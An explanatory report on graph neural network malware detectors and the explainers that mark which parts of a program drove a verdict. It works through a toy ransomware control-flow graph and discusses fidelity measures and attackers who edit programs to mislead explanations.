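# Can explanations of graph-based malware detectors be trusted when an attacker can edit the program?

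## What is a graph-based malware detector, and who might want to mislead it?

Malware is software written to harm, spy on or extort money from the people whose computers it infects. A graph-based malware detector converts a file into a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges), and classifies the graph as malware or not. The classifier is usually a graph neural network (GNN), a neural network that classifies nodes or whole graphs by repeatedly passing information along the edges. It outputs a probability without an explanation, so researchers add a second algorithm, the explainer, which runs after training and marks the nodes or edges that the verdict depends on. The marked part is called the explanatory subgraph.

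In malware detection, unlike in most uses of machine learning, the attacker writes everything that the detector and the explainer receive, and can rewrite it at will.

### From program to graph

*A Survey on Malware Detection with Graph Representation Learning* (Bilot, El Madhoun and colleagues, 2023) lists six kinds of graph that detectors use. Two appear throughout the literature on explanations. In a control-flow graph, the nodes are basic blocks (runs of instructions without a jump), and the edges are the possible jumps between them. In a function call graph, the nodes are functions, and the edges show which function calls which.

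A toy program with six blocks in its control-flow graph illustrates the difference. It imitates ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. The numbers in the last two columns are invented for a later calculation.

| Block | What it does | Can jump to | Calls to system functions | Value after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Lists the files in a folder and checks whether there are any | B2, B6 | 3 | 2 |
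| B2 | Opens the next file and checks whether it is a document | B3, B4 | 3 | 3 |
| B3 | Encrypts the document | B4 | 6 | 3 |
| B4 | Checks whether any files remain | B2, B5 | 0 | 3 |
| B5 | Displays the demand for money | B6 | 3 | 1 |
| B6 | Finishes | none | 0 | 2 |

The jump from B4 back to B2 makes a loop, so the program works through the folder file by file. A function call graph of the same program would leave out the loop. It might have a node for the main function, with one edge to a function that encrypts a file and another to a function that displays the demand, but it wouldn't show that the encryption happens once per document.

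Real graphs are larger than the toy program's, though the difference is smaller for single functions than for whole call graphs. *HiGraph* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains both kinds of graph for 499,981 Android apps, with a control-flow graph nested inside each node of the call graph. The average function has about 12 blocks, twice as many as in the toy program, and the average call graph has 741 functions. That count omits many functions because *HiGraph* concentrates on those written by the apps' own developers and on calls connected with sensitive system functions. In *Better Call Graphs* (Hossain, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 10,057 more recent apps, the average call graph has about 27,000 functions and 58,000 calls.

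Reverse-engineering tools produce these graphs, either from the program's file without running it (static analysis) or from a record of what the program does in an isolated machine (dynamic analysis). According to *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2025), static analysis takes few resources, but packing and obfuscation, two ways of disguising code, make it harder. Dynamic analysis handles disguised code better, but it takes more resources and covers less of the program because it records only the paths taken during the test.

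Each node also has a list of numbers called its features. Chen and colleagues give every block 11 features, including counts of seven kinds of instruction and the number of outgoing edges. *A Research and Development Portfolio of GNN Centric Malware Detection* (2025) encodes a block's assembly instructions in a 439-bit vector that records fields such as the operation code. MalNet, a widely used collection of Android call graphs, has far less detail because its makers removed the functions' names and code, so detectors for it usually describe a function only by how many links it and its neighbours have. An explainer for such a detector can point only to a function's position in the graph.

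### One round of message passing

A GNN combines the features with the shape of the graph by message passing. In each round, every node mixes its neighbours' values with its own. The simplest rule averages them and ignores the direction of the edges. In the toy program, with the number of calls to system functions as the only feature, block B4 starts at 0 because it makes no such calls. Its neighbours B2, B3 and B5 have 3, 6 and 3, so its new value is (0 + 3 + 6 + 3) / 4 = 3. This value is high because B4 is next to the block that encrypts. A second round would bring in information from blocks two steps away.

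After the last round, a pooling step merges the nodes into one summary of the whole graph. Here, averaging the six new values gives 14/6, or about 2.3. A final layer turns the summary into a probability that the program is malicious.

A working GNN performs the same operation on long lists of numbers and adds weights that training adjusts. For the graph convolutional network, one of the standard designs, Bilot and colleagues give the rule as

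$$H^{(k)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A+I)\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(k-1)}\,W^{(k)}\right)$$

The matrix $H^{(k)}$ has one row per node and holds the nodes' values after round $k$; $H^{(0)}$ holds the original features. $A$ is the adjacency matrix, with a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. Adding the identity matrix $I$ links each node to itself, so that the sum includes its own value. $\tilde{D}$ holds the number of links each node has, including the link to itself. To keep heavily connected nodes from dominating, the formula divides each contribution by the square root of the product of the counts at both ends, whereas the toy rule divides by the node's own count. $W^{(k)}$ contains the trained weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. GraphSAGE, another common design, averages the values of a fixed-size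 sample of neighbours and appends the result to the node's own values before applying the weights.

Because the edges determine which values mix, changing one edge changes the numbers even if every block stays the same. If the toy program could also jump from B1 straight to B3, B1's value after the first round would be 3 instead of 2, and the second round would pass the difference to all of B1's neighbours.

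### Why detectors use graphs, and how well they do

Older antivirus tools compare a file with signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware. Hossain and colleagues explain that this method breaks down because a minor change to the source code can produce very different compiled code, even though the pattern of calls between functions barely changes. Chen and colleagues give the example of CryptoLocker, a ransomware family that replaced its encryption scheme but kept the same workflow of finding files, encrypting them and notifying the victim. A graph should record that workflow under either scheme. However, this argument only covers changes that happen to leave the graph intact. A malware author who knows that the detector uses graphs has a reason to change the graph itself.

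The signal is also weaker than the example suggests. When Chen and colleagues compared malicious with harmless apps, simple summaries of the call graphs hardly differed. The clearest difference was in the functions' cyclomatic complexity, a measure of branching. For one function, it equals the number of possible jumps minus the number of blocks, plus two. It averaged 5.20 in malware and 4.09 in harmless apps, a gap of roughly half a standard deviation. The toy program has eight possible jumps and six blocks, so it scores 4 and would look harmless on this measure.

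Published scores used to look nearly perfect. Bilot and colleagues cite a call-graph detector with an F1 score of 99.68% on Drebin, a collection of malware from 2010 to 2012. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged files that are malicious, with recall, the share of malware that the detector flags. Work from 2025 reports much less favorable results, for at least three reasons.

Hossain and colleagues found that about 40% of MalNet-Tiny, a standard benchmark with 5,000 graphs, consists of repackaged copies, so the same graph can appear in both the training and test data. On their own collection, which has no exact duplicates, the best method reached 77.1% accuracy in sorting apps into harmless software and 25 types of malware. Its macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes and so gives rare types equal weight, was only 18.8%. Always answering "harmless" would have given 59.5%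 accuracy and a macro-F1 of 2.9%. The best method was a random forest, an older technique, using graph statistics and general facts about the app, while the GNNs stayed below 73% accuracy. The task is hard, since several of the types have fewer than ten examples.

Another reason is that classifiers can do worse on unfamiliar malware. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification* (Tran, Said and colleagues, 2025), classifiers that score above 94% on MalNet-Tiny lost up to 45% when tested on variants that had not appeared in training. Giving the nodes features from the functions' code recovered part of the loss.

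Detectors also become less accurate with age at the simpler task of deciding whether an app is malicious. Chen and colleagues kept the proportion of malware near one app in ten, their estimate of the real-world figure. Their best detector reached a macro-F1 of 0.761 on apps from the same year as its training data. A different model, trained on apps from 2012, scored 0.69 on apps from 2013 and 0.50 on those from 2016, barely above the roughly 0.47 that a detector would score at that proportion by calling every app harmless. When trained on 2016 apps, the same model scored 0.81 to 0.83 for three years before its score fell too.

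Industry also uses program graphs without GNNs. In August 2025, Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* described an agent that runs on large language models and starts by reconstructing a file's control-flow graph. On a public set of Windows drivers, its precision was 0.98 and its recall was 0.83. On nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated systems had failed to classify, its precision was 0.89 and its recall was 0.26. The agent logs the evidence for each verdict so that security teams can review it, and GNN explainers are meant to serve the same need.

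### What an analyst does with an explanation

A security team receives far more alerts than it can study, and some of the verdicts behind them are wrong. The team can use explanations at several stages of its work, starting with triage. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) defines malware triage as the automated ranking of incoming Windows program files so that investigators open the riskiest first. It also explains which features contributed to each file's score, so an analyst can quickly see whether a high score is based on something serious.

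The analyst then searches for the malicious code. An average app has 27,000 functions, so nobody reads them all. The detector in *LLM-Enhanced Hierarchical Heterogeneous Graph Representation Learning for Malicious Python Package Detection* (2026) narrows the search by removing one function at a time from the graph of a flagged package and measuring how far the probability of malware falls. Other explainers use quite different methods. In the toy program, a good explanation would direct the analyst to B3 and the loop around it.

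Explanations also help researchers check the detector. Shokouhinejad and colleagues note that researchers often collect their harmless samples from the Windows operating system itself, so a model can learn to separate Windows files from all others instead of harmless files from malicious ones. The model may still get excellent test scores, but explanations that repeatedly highlight traits of Microsoft's own files would reveal the mistake.

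Evidence of how much practitioners value explanations comes mainly from interviews. For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners in 2021 and 2022 about security tools that use machine learning, of which graph-based detectors are only one kind. Fifteen thought that highlighting the most important features would help. Ten wanted explanations to judge whether the model was right, and nine to understand the security event. They expected to check the output themselves; one said, "I don't know anyone who doesn't investigate before reacting." But an explanation guides that investigation, and some interviewees feared that a wrong one would waste an analyst's time or lead the analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm. Few named robustness against attackers as a key factor in choosing a tool, which suggests that most were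 not looking out for manipulated explanations, even though they would be the ones harmed. The sample is small, and Mink and colleagues do not claim that it represents the profession.

### Who might attack, and what they might want

The standard scheme for classifying such attackers comes from *SoK* (Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024), which systematizes published attacks on explanations. It separates what an attacker controls from what the attacker wants.

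An adversary may control the input. This is the usual case for malware, because its author can edit the file before releasing it. Another adversary may control the model, for instance by changing its weights before someone installs it, but must keep its accuracy high enough to pass the buyer's tests. An adversary could also influence the model through its training data, which is plausible here because, as Shokouhinejad and colleagues note, public malware collections depend on samples that volunteers submit. Noppel and Wressnegger considered it an open question whether poisoning the data is a practical way to distort explanations. The most powerful adversary runs the whole system and can show explanations computed from a different, more presentable model. This adversary is more likely to be a dishonest vendor than a malware author.

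From here on, this report focuses mainly on an adversary who edits the input, which requires no access to the defender's machines. Most published attacks on explanations assume the same kind of adversary. Studies of these attacks normally set a perturbation budget, which is the largest number of changes the attacker may make. In a graph, those changes are usually added or deleted edges.

The goals differ in what happens to the verdict and to the explanation:

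| Attack | Noppel and Wressnegger's term | Verdict | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion attack | Prediction-only | Changed | Ignored |
| Explanation attack | Prediction-preserving | Kept | Changed |
| Joint attack | Explanation-preserving | Changed | Kept as it was |
| Joint attack | Dual | Changed | Changed as well |

An evasion attack on the toy program would get it classified as harmless. How far attackers can go without breaking the malware is a large subject of its own. An explanation attack would leave the verdict "malicious" unchanged and move the explanatory subgraph from B3 to, say, B1 and B6. This could still help the attacker, even though the detector still raises an alarm, because an analyst who finds only a folder listing and an exit in the marked blocks may well dismiss the alarm as an error, which is what Mink's interviewees feared.

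A joint attack makes the detector give the wrong verdict and also keeps the edit out of the explanation. This matters when someone also reviews programs judged harmless, or when a defender uses explanations to catch evasion, because an explanation that marked the edges the attacker had added would reveal the attack. The attacker can avoid this by keeping the explanation close to the original or by steering it towards a different, innocent part of the program. A dual attack counts as a joint attack here only if the new explanation omits the edit.

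Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system's internals, including the model's weights. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of network or its training data. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the internals, though many studies allow this attacker to submit files and observe the results. An attacker may also know the detector well but not know which explainer the analysts use. White-box attacks are the harshest test of a defence, but an attack that succeeds with black-box knowledge is stronger evidence of the danger from an ordinary malware author.

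## How does an explainer decide which part of a program mattered?

Most explainers for GNNs hide part of a graph, run the classifier again and measure how much its output changes. Large graphs have too many possible parts to try them all. The toy program has seven links between its blocks if the direction of the jumps is ignored, which gives 2⁷ = 128 subsets of links. A call graph with 58,000 calls, the average in Hossain and colleagues' collection, has 2⁵⁸⁰⁰⁰. Explainers differ mainly in how they avoid checking every subset.

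### Learning a mask

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, introduced the first explainer meant for any GNN and any task on graphs. Their starting point is a quantity from information theory. They look for the small subgraph $G_S$ with the highest mutual information with the prediction $Y$:

$$MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G_S)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is constant because the classifier is already trained, so the task is to find a small subgraph for which the classifier's prediction is as certain as possible.

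To avoid the search through subsets, GNNExplainer gives each edge a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. Together these numbers form the mask $M$. An edge with the value 1 works normally, an edge with 0 is as good as deleted, and an edge with 0.3 passes on 30% of its usual message. Because the values can change by small amounts, gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, can also improve a mask. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, write the loss that this kind of explainer minimizes as

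$$L(M) = \ell\big(f(G_M),\, y\big) + C(M)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $G_M$ is the masked graph and $y$ is the original verdict. The prediction loss $\ell$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to $y$ on the masked graph, so it is near zero when the classifier remains confident in $y$. $C(M)$ is a penalty on the mask, without which keeping every edge would usually be a good answer. GNNExplainer penalizes the sum of the mask values, which keeps the explanation small, and the entropy of each value, which pushes values towards 0 or 1 because entropy is highest at 0.5 and zero at both ends.

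The procedure is then:

1. Give every edge a starting value.
2. Run the classifier on the masked graph and compute $L(M)$.
3. Change the mask a little in the direction that lowers the loss: $M \leftarrow M - r\,\partial L/\partial M$, where $r$ is the step size. The classifier's own weights stay fixed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Report the $k$ edges with the highest values as the explanatory subgraph.

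The user chooses $k$, because the mask ranks the edges but doesn't mark where the important part of a program ends. Ying and colleagues set $k$ to 10 for real graphs, such as molecules, and to the size of the planted pattern for artificial graphs. The chosen edges don't have to be connected to each other when the classifier labels whole graphs, as malware detectors do. GNNExplainer can learn a second mask for the nodes' features in the same way.

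### A mask by hand

The toy detector needs a final layer before there is a verdict to explain. Let it turn the average block value $a$ into a probability of malware:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-12(a-1)}}$$

For the whole program, the six block values add up to 14, so $a$ is 14/6 and $p$ is above 0.9999. Of the 14, 4.75 comes from the blocks' own counts and 9.25 arrives over the links. The link between B2 and B3, for instance, brings 6/4 = 1.5 to B2 and 3/3 = 1 to B3. Applying a mask multiplies whatever each link carries by that link's mask value and leaves the divisors unchanged.

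| Link | Contribution to the sum | Mask at the start | Mask after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| B2–B3 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| B1–B2 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| B3–B4 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| B1–B6 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| B5–B6 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| B2–B4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| B4–B5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

With every mask value at 0.5, the sum is 4.75 + 4.625 = 9.375, the average is 1.56 and $p$ is 0.9988. The prediction loss is −ln 0.9988, or about 0.0012. Let the penalty be 0.003 times the sum of the mask values, ignoring the entropy part. For a link that contributes $w$, the gradient is

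$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m} = 0.003 - 2(1-p)\,w \approx 0.003 - 0.00234\,w$$

The penalty therefore lowers the mask value of any link that contributes less than about 1.28, while the values of the other three links rise. The last column of the table shows the result for a step size of 100, which is large only because the gradients are so small. With further, smaller steps, the mask settles at 1 for B2–B3 and B1–B2, 0.30 for B3–B4, and 0 for everything else. For $k = 3$, this gives a sensible explanation, the path from B1 to B4 through the block that encrypts.

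### Several masks can be almost equally good

The same detector can also score other choices of three links.

| Links kept | Average value | Probability of malware | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2.33 | above 0.9999 | 0.0000 |
| B1–B2, B2–B3, B3–B4 | 1.75 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| B2–B3, B3–B4, B2–B4 | 1.58 | 0.9991 | 0.0009 |
| B1–B2, B1–B6, B5–B6 | 1.42 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 |
| None | 0.79 | 0.08 | 2.58 |

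The third row is the loop around the encryption. The fourth shares no links with it and leaves out B3, so an analyst would see a folder listing, a file being opened, a message and an exit. Yet the two losses differ by only 0.006, while cutting every link gives a loss of 2.58. The penalty is also the same for both masks, since each keeps three links. The program contains more evidence than the detector needs, because an average well above 1 is enough for a confident verdict and many sets of links produce one.

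In the toy case, gradient descent still finds the best mask every time, because the loss has only one minimum. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed for real GNNs, where the loss can have many local minima. They report only that gradient descent "often" reaches a local minimum that gives a good explanation.

GNNExplainer can give different explanations for the same input. In *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran it twice on a sentence that a GNN had classified as positive using a graph of the sentence's words. The sentence is a prediction that a film won't win any Academy Awards but will win some hearts. The first run marked "definitely win some hearts", while the second marked "win academy awards", which is negated in the sentence.

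Zhao and colleagues trace the problem to the loss, which depends only on the final prediction. A subgraph can preserve that prediction by supplying different evidence from what the classifier used on the whole graph. It can also preserve it by accident, because a graph missing most of its edges may be unlike anything in the training data, which makes the classifier's output unreliable. They therefore also require the classifier's internal values for the subgraph to resemble those for the whole graph. For malware, near-ties between masks are a further problem, because a small edit to the program may be enough to change which mask ranks higher.

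### One network for many graphs

GNNExplainer learns a new mask from scratch for every graph, which is slow for a team with thousands of alerts. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduces PGExplainer, which instead trains a second neural network to produce the masks.

After message passing, a GNN has a list of numbers for every node. PGExplainer's network takes the lists for the two nodes an edge connects and returns a score $\omega$, which is converted into the probability that the edge belongs in the explanation. A score of 2 gives a probability of 0.88. During training, PGExplainer draws random masks from these probabilities, runs the classifier on the masked graphs and compares the results with the original verdicts. It then adjusts the network to reduce the difference, again penalizing large explanations and probabilities near 0.5.

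A random yes or no has no gradient, so the draw takes a softened form. PGExplainer picks a random number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 and computes the edge's mask value as

$$\hat{e} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is now the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the result is to a plain yes or no. For $\omega = 2$ and an unlucky draw of $\epsilon = 0.1$, the mask value is 0.45 at a temperature of 1 and 0.12 at a temperature of 0.1.

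Once trained, the network can explain a new graph in one pass. Luo and colleagues found it up to 108 times as fast as GNNExplainer. Using one network for every program also makes the explanations more uniform, since two edges whose ends the classifier represents in the same way get the same score in every program. But a mistake the network has learned will also recur in every program.

### Searching for a connected subgraph

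GNNExplainer and PGExplainer can select edges that are scattered across the graph. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, argue that people understand a connected subgraph more easily, and their explainer, SubgraphX, considers only connected subgraphs.

SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs. Each round starts with the whole graph and removes one node at a time, along with its edges. If a removal splits the graph, the search keeps only the largest piece. The round ends when that piece is small enough. The search favors removals that led to high scores in earlier rounds, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the explanation was the highest-scoring small piece found after 20 rounds.

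The score is a Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides the winnings of a team fairly among its players. The players $P$ are the candidate subgraph $G_i$, counted as one player, and each of the other nodes:

$$\phi(G_i) = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{G_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{G_i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is how much the classifier's probability rises when $G_i$ joins a group $S$ of other players. The fraction in front weights the groups so that every order of joining counts equally. Players outside the group stay in the graph, but with all their features set to zero.

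The toy program shows why averaging over groups is useful, since testing B3 with only one group of blocks would be misleading. If all blocks are blank, restoring B3 raises the probability of malware from almost 0 to 0.12. If B2 is already present, restoring B3 raises it from 0.007 to 0.993. If B1, B2 and B5 are all present, the probability is already close to 1, and B3 adds just 0.002. Over all the groups, B3's Shapley value is 0.40, against 0.24 for B2 and 0.18 each for B1 and B5. B4 and B6 get zero because they call no system functions, so blanking them changes nothing, even though B4 contains the check for whether to repeat the loop. In this toy at least, the method can't credit a block whose only contribution is to connect others.

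Exact Shapley values take so long to compute that Yuan and colleagues gave up after more than ten hours. SubgraphX instead approximates them from 100 random groups of nearby nodes. This still took 78 seconds per graph for molecules with an average of 25 atoms, compared with 16 seconds for GNNExplainer and 0.02 seconds for PGExplainer after six minutes of training. To save time, SubgraphX also limits its search to 12 candidate nodes for removal at each step. Twenty rounds of this search may cover a molecule reasonably well, but perhaps not a program with thousands of blocks.

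### Gradients as a shortcut

Gradient-based attribution, the oldest approach, measures how much the prediction would change if an edge or a feature changed very slightly. It doesn't need to search, because one backward pass through the classifier computes this for the whole input. Grad-CAM is a well-known example.

Ying and colleagues object that gradients can saturate. In the toy program, the detector's confidence is so high that the gradient for its most important link, B2–B3, is less than one in a million, although cutting all the links would reverse the verdict. They add that links make the problem worse, because a link either exists or doesn't, and a gradient describes only very small changes. In their tests, a gradient method missed patterns that GNNExplainer found.

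In the experiments in *Zorro* (2021), which introduced another explainer, two simple gradient methods did better than three other explainers on an artificial graph with planted patterns. Of the nodes that the gradient methods marked, 87% and 89% belonged to the patterns, compared with 72% for SubgraphX, 40% for GNNExplainer and 19% for PGExplainer. The gradient methods took a hundredth of a second per explanation, while SubgraphX took more than 80 minutes. However, the gradient methods did less well on real citation networks, so the ranking of explainers seems to depend heavily on the test.

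### An explainer for malware

*CFGExplainer* (Herath, Wakodikar and colleagues, 2022) is an explainer designed specifically for malware control-flow graphs, the first of its kind according to Shokouhinejad and colleagues. It ranks blocks instead of edges because blocks contain the code that an analyst reads.

CFGExplainer first trains two small networks together. One takes the numbers that the GNN computed for a block and gives the block a score between 0 and 1. CFGExplainer multiplies the block's numbers by this score and passes them to the other network, which predicts the class that the GNN assigned. If a useful block gets a low score, the prediction gets worse and training raises the score, so nobody has to label blocks by hand.

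This setup differs from GNNExplainer's in two ways that affect what the scores mean. First, the loss has no penalty on the scores, so nothing directly forces the scores of unimportant blocks towards zero, and only the order of the scores is informative. Second, a new network makes the prediction instead of the GNN's own final layer. A high score therefore means that a block helps this new network reproduce the GNN's answers, which is probably related to how much the GNN itself relied on the block but isn't the same thing.

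To explain one program, CFGExplainer scores all the blocks and cuts off the lowest-scoring 10% by deleting every jump to and from them. It then runs the GNN on the remaining graph, rescores the blocks and cuts again, until only a tenth of the blocks are left. It has to rescore them because each cut changes the messages that the remaining blocks receive. CFGExplainer ranks the blocks in reverse order of removal, with the last ones left at the top.

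Herath and colleagues tested it on 1,056 graphs, divided equally among 11 families of Windows malware and one class of harmless programs. The largest graph had 7,352 blocks. Each block had 12 features, nearly all of them counts of different kinds of instruction. The GNN identified the family correctly 98% of the time. An explanation here therefore addresses why a program looks like one family and not another, which is a narrower question than why it looks malicious.

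They then kept only the top-ranked blocks of each program and checked whether the same GNN still classified it correctly. Random guessing would be right 8% of the time.

| Explainer | Accuracy with top 10% of blocks | Accuracy with top 20% | Time per explanation | Training beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFGExplainer | 52% | 71% | 3.9 min | 2 h 11 min |
| PGExplainer | 19% | 34% | 6.4 min | 2 h 46 min |
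| SubgraphX | 16% | 20% | 127.8 min | none |
| GNNExplainer | 11% | 17% | 42.8 min | none |

SubgraphX's 16% depends partly on a probable misprint in its accuracy for the Vundo family, which is listed as 67% with 10% of the blocks but 17% with 20%. CFGExplainer's accuracy with the top 20% of blocks ranges from 45% for the Sdbot family to 96% for Swizzor.

The lead is large, but the test suits CFGExplainer. The test keeps some blocks and removes the rest, and CFGExplainer ranks blocks, whereas GNNExplainer and PGExplainer rank edges and SubgraphX looks for one connected piece. CFGExplainer is also trained to tell these 12 classes apart, which is what the test measures. A program that has lost 80% of its blocks is the kind of unfamiliar graph that Zhao and colleagues warn about, so some of the low scores may be due more to the GNN handling such graphs poorly than to a bad choice of blocks.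 Still, the three general explainers did poorly enough to show that good results on molecules don't automatically carry over to programs.

### What the top 20% of blocks contained

Herath and colleagues also read the code in the top 20% of blocks, for 11 to 15 samples from each family. This is still a lot to read, about 1,470 blocks in the largest graph. In nine of the 11 families, they found code that overwrote or otherwise handled a function's result immediately after the call, which they interpret as manipulation. Six families used XOR in ways that suggest hidden or encrypted data. Bagle and Vundo contained instructions that do nothing, a common way of disguising code.

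The most detailed case is Ldpinch, which steals passwords. Its top blocks included calls to Windows functions that start new threads, read data and send it over the network, and others that receive data and pass it on. An analyst could reconstruct much of the theft from these calls.

The findings are weaker as evidence about the classifier. Harmless software also commonly handles a function's result right after the call, and a pattern that nine families share can't explain how the GNN tells them apart. The analysis also covers only the highlighted blocks, so it doesn't show whether the same patterns are just as common in the other 80%. The Ldpinch case has a more basic problem, because the GNN's features include the number of call instructions in a block but not the names of the functions called. The GNN couldn't distinguish a call that sends data over the network from a harmless one, so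 the story of password theft comes from the analysts who read the blocks, and the GNN must have recognized Ldpinch by something else.

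## What would make such an explanation trustworthy?

CFGExplainer's explanation for Ldpinch was plausible because analysts saw password theft in the top blocks. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it matches what a human expert considers the real cause. It is faithful to the degree that it identifies what the classifier used, and the analysts' reading is poor evidence of that. It is stable to the degree that it stays the same when a slight change to the input leaves the verdict unchanged.

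An analyst looking for the malicious code needs a plausible explanation, but a researcher who suspects that a detector has merely learned to recognize Microsoft's files needs a faithful one, even if it looks absurd, because the detector's reasons may be absurd. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give an example. They trained a language model to answer multiple-choice questions about a text and then deleted the questions. The model still chose the same answer 64% of the time. For many of those answers, a faithful explanation would have to ignore the question, which no human reader would accept. Ju and colleagues concede that agreement with human judgment has some value, since most explainers never see human annotations, but they reject it as a measure of faithfulness.

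Faithfulness is also harder to check because, except in artificial data, researchers rarely have a known correct explanation to compare with (*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, 2026). They therefore delete parts of the graph and observe how the classifier's output changes.

### Fidelity, necessity and sufficiency

*Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, gives the standard scores. Let $f$ be the probability of the predicted class, $G$ the whole graph and $S$ the explanatory subgraph. Then

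$$\text{Fidelity}^{+} = f(G) - f(G \text{ without } S), \qquad \text{Fidelity}^{-} = f(G) - f(S)$$

Fidelity+ measures necessity, so a high value means that the classifier loses confidence in its verdict when the explanation is removed. Fidelity− measures sufficiency. A value near zero is good because it means that the explanation alone supports the verdict. Researchers average both scores over many graphs. Some count changed predictions instead of measuring changes in probability, which makes the scores less sensitive. Herath and colleagues tested sufficiency by having the GNN recognize malware from its top-ranked blocks.

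The rows below show how far the two scores can differ for the toy detector. The first row is the explanation the mask produced, and the second is the rival explanation, which omits the encrypting block.

| Links in the explanation | Fidelity− | Fidelity+ |
|---|---|---|
| B1–B2, B2–B3, B3–B4 | 0.0001 | 0.011 |
| B1–B2, B1–B6, B5–B6 | 0.0067 | 0.0002 |
| All seven | 0 | 0.92 |

Because the program contains surplus evidence, either short explanation is almost enough on its own to produce the detector's verdict, but removing it barely changes that verdict. The full list of links scores best in both columns, yet it is useless to an analyst. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* that all such scores, including their own, have this limitation. Explainers can therefore be compared fairly only if their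 explanations are about the same size.

### What deletion does to a graph

The figures in the table come from blocking the messages that a link carries without changing the divisors in the averages. Deleting the links gives a different result, because a block without neighbors keeps its own count undiluted. With all seven links gone, the six values add up to 15, the average is 2.5, and the toy detector still classifies the program as malware with full confidence. The Fidelity+ of the full list falls from 0.92 to practically zero.

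Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, tested whether the choice between blocking an edge's messages and deleting the edge matters in trained networks. They ranked each graph's edges once under each operation, then scored both rankings under both operations. For GIN, a type of GNN that adds up messages without rescaling them, they proved that the two operations are equivalent, and their measurements agreed. The other two types rescale messages according to a node's neighbors. In nine of 11 usable combinations of these networks with a dataset, each ranking scored higher under the operation used to build it. An explainer can therefore look better than its competitors because its designers and evaluators happened to remove edges in the same way. Ju and colleagues found the same weakness in tests on text, where they could make any of three explainers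 come first by changing how the test altered the words.

Deletion also creates the unfamiliar graphs that Zhao and colleagues warn about. Zheng and colleagues give the example of MUTAG, a set of molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations. Chemists attribute many of the positive cases to a group of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms, so the right explanation has only two edges. The molecules in the training data are far larger, so a change in the output reflects both the lost evidence and the unfamiliar input. *GInX-Eval* (2023) describes this risk as greater for graphs than for other data because graphs are discrete.

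To find out how much this distorts the scores, Zheng and colleagues took four datasets in which the correct explanation is known. They removed more and more of the correct edges from these explanations, added wrong ones, and checked whether fidelity got worse. If the measures worked perfectly, the rank correlation between the damage and the score would be −1 for Fidelity+ and +1 for Fidelity−. The correlations were −0.92 and 0.82 for a graph convolutional network on BA-2motifs, a dataset of artificial graphs. On MUTAG they were −0.19 and −0.28, so Fidelity− tended to improve as the explanations got worse.

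The proposed remedy, robust fidelity, deletes only a random tenth of the explanation, or of everything else, and averages over 50 draws, so the damaged graph still resembles the original. The correlations were 0.99 or stronger in the right direction for seven of eight combinations of network and dataset. In the eighth, both the old and new measures ranked the explanations almost exactly backwards, perhaps because the network was badly suited to the task. The test also assumes that the networks use the planted patterns. Where the evidence is redundant, as in the toy program, deleting a tenth of it may change nothing.

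### Measures that disagree

*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) shows that the existing measures of faithfulness are not interchangeable. It expresses them all in one form, in which each measure specifies which changes to the graph it allows and how it compares the outputs. The degree of sufficiency depends on how much the output changes on average when the rest of the graph changes, and the degree of necessity on how much it changes on average when the explanation changes. The paper proves that, for some classifiers and graphs, allowing different changes can move the same explanation's score across the whole possible range.

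One experiment scored the explanations of three networks (LECI, GSAT and CIGA) for sufficiency on artificial graphs, and some rankings changed with the version of the test. The first version could replace the part of a graph outside the explanation with that of another graph or delete random edges, while the second only deleted edges. On graphs like those in training, LECI led GSAT by 81 to 78 in the first version but trailed it by 82 to 84 in the second. On unfamiliar graphs, CIGA led LECI by 85 to 83 in the first version but trailed it by 86 to 88 in the second. These gaps are small compared with the variation between training runs, which had standard deviations of up to nine points, so the proof is stronger evidence than the experiment.

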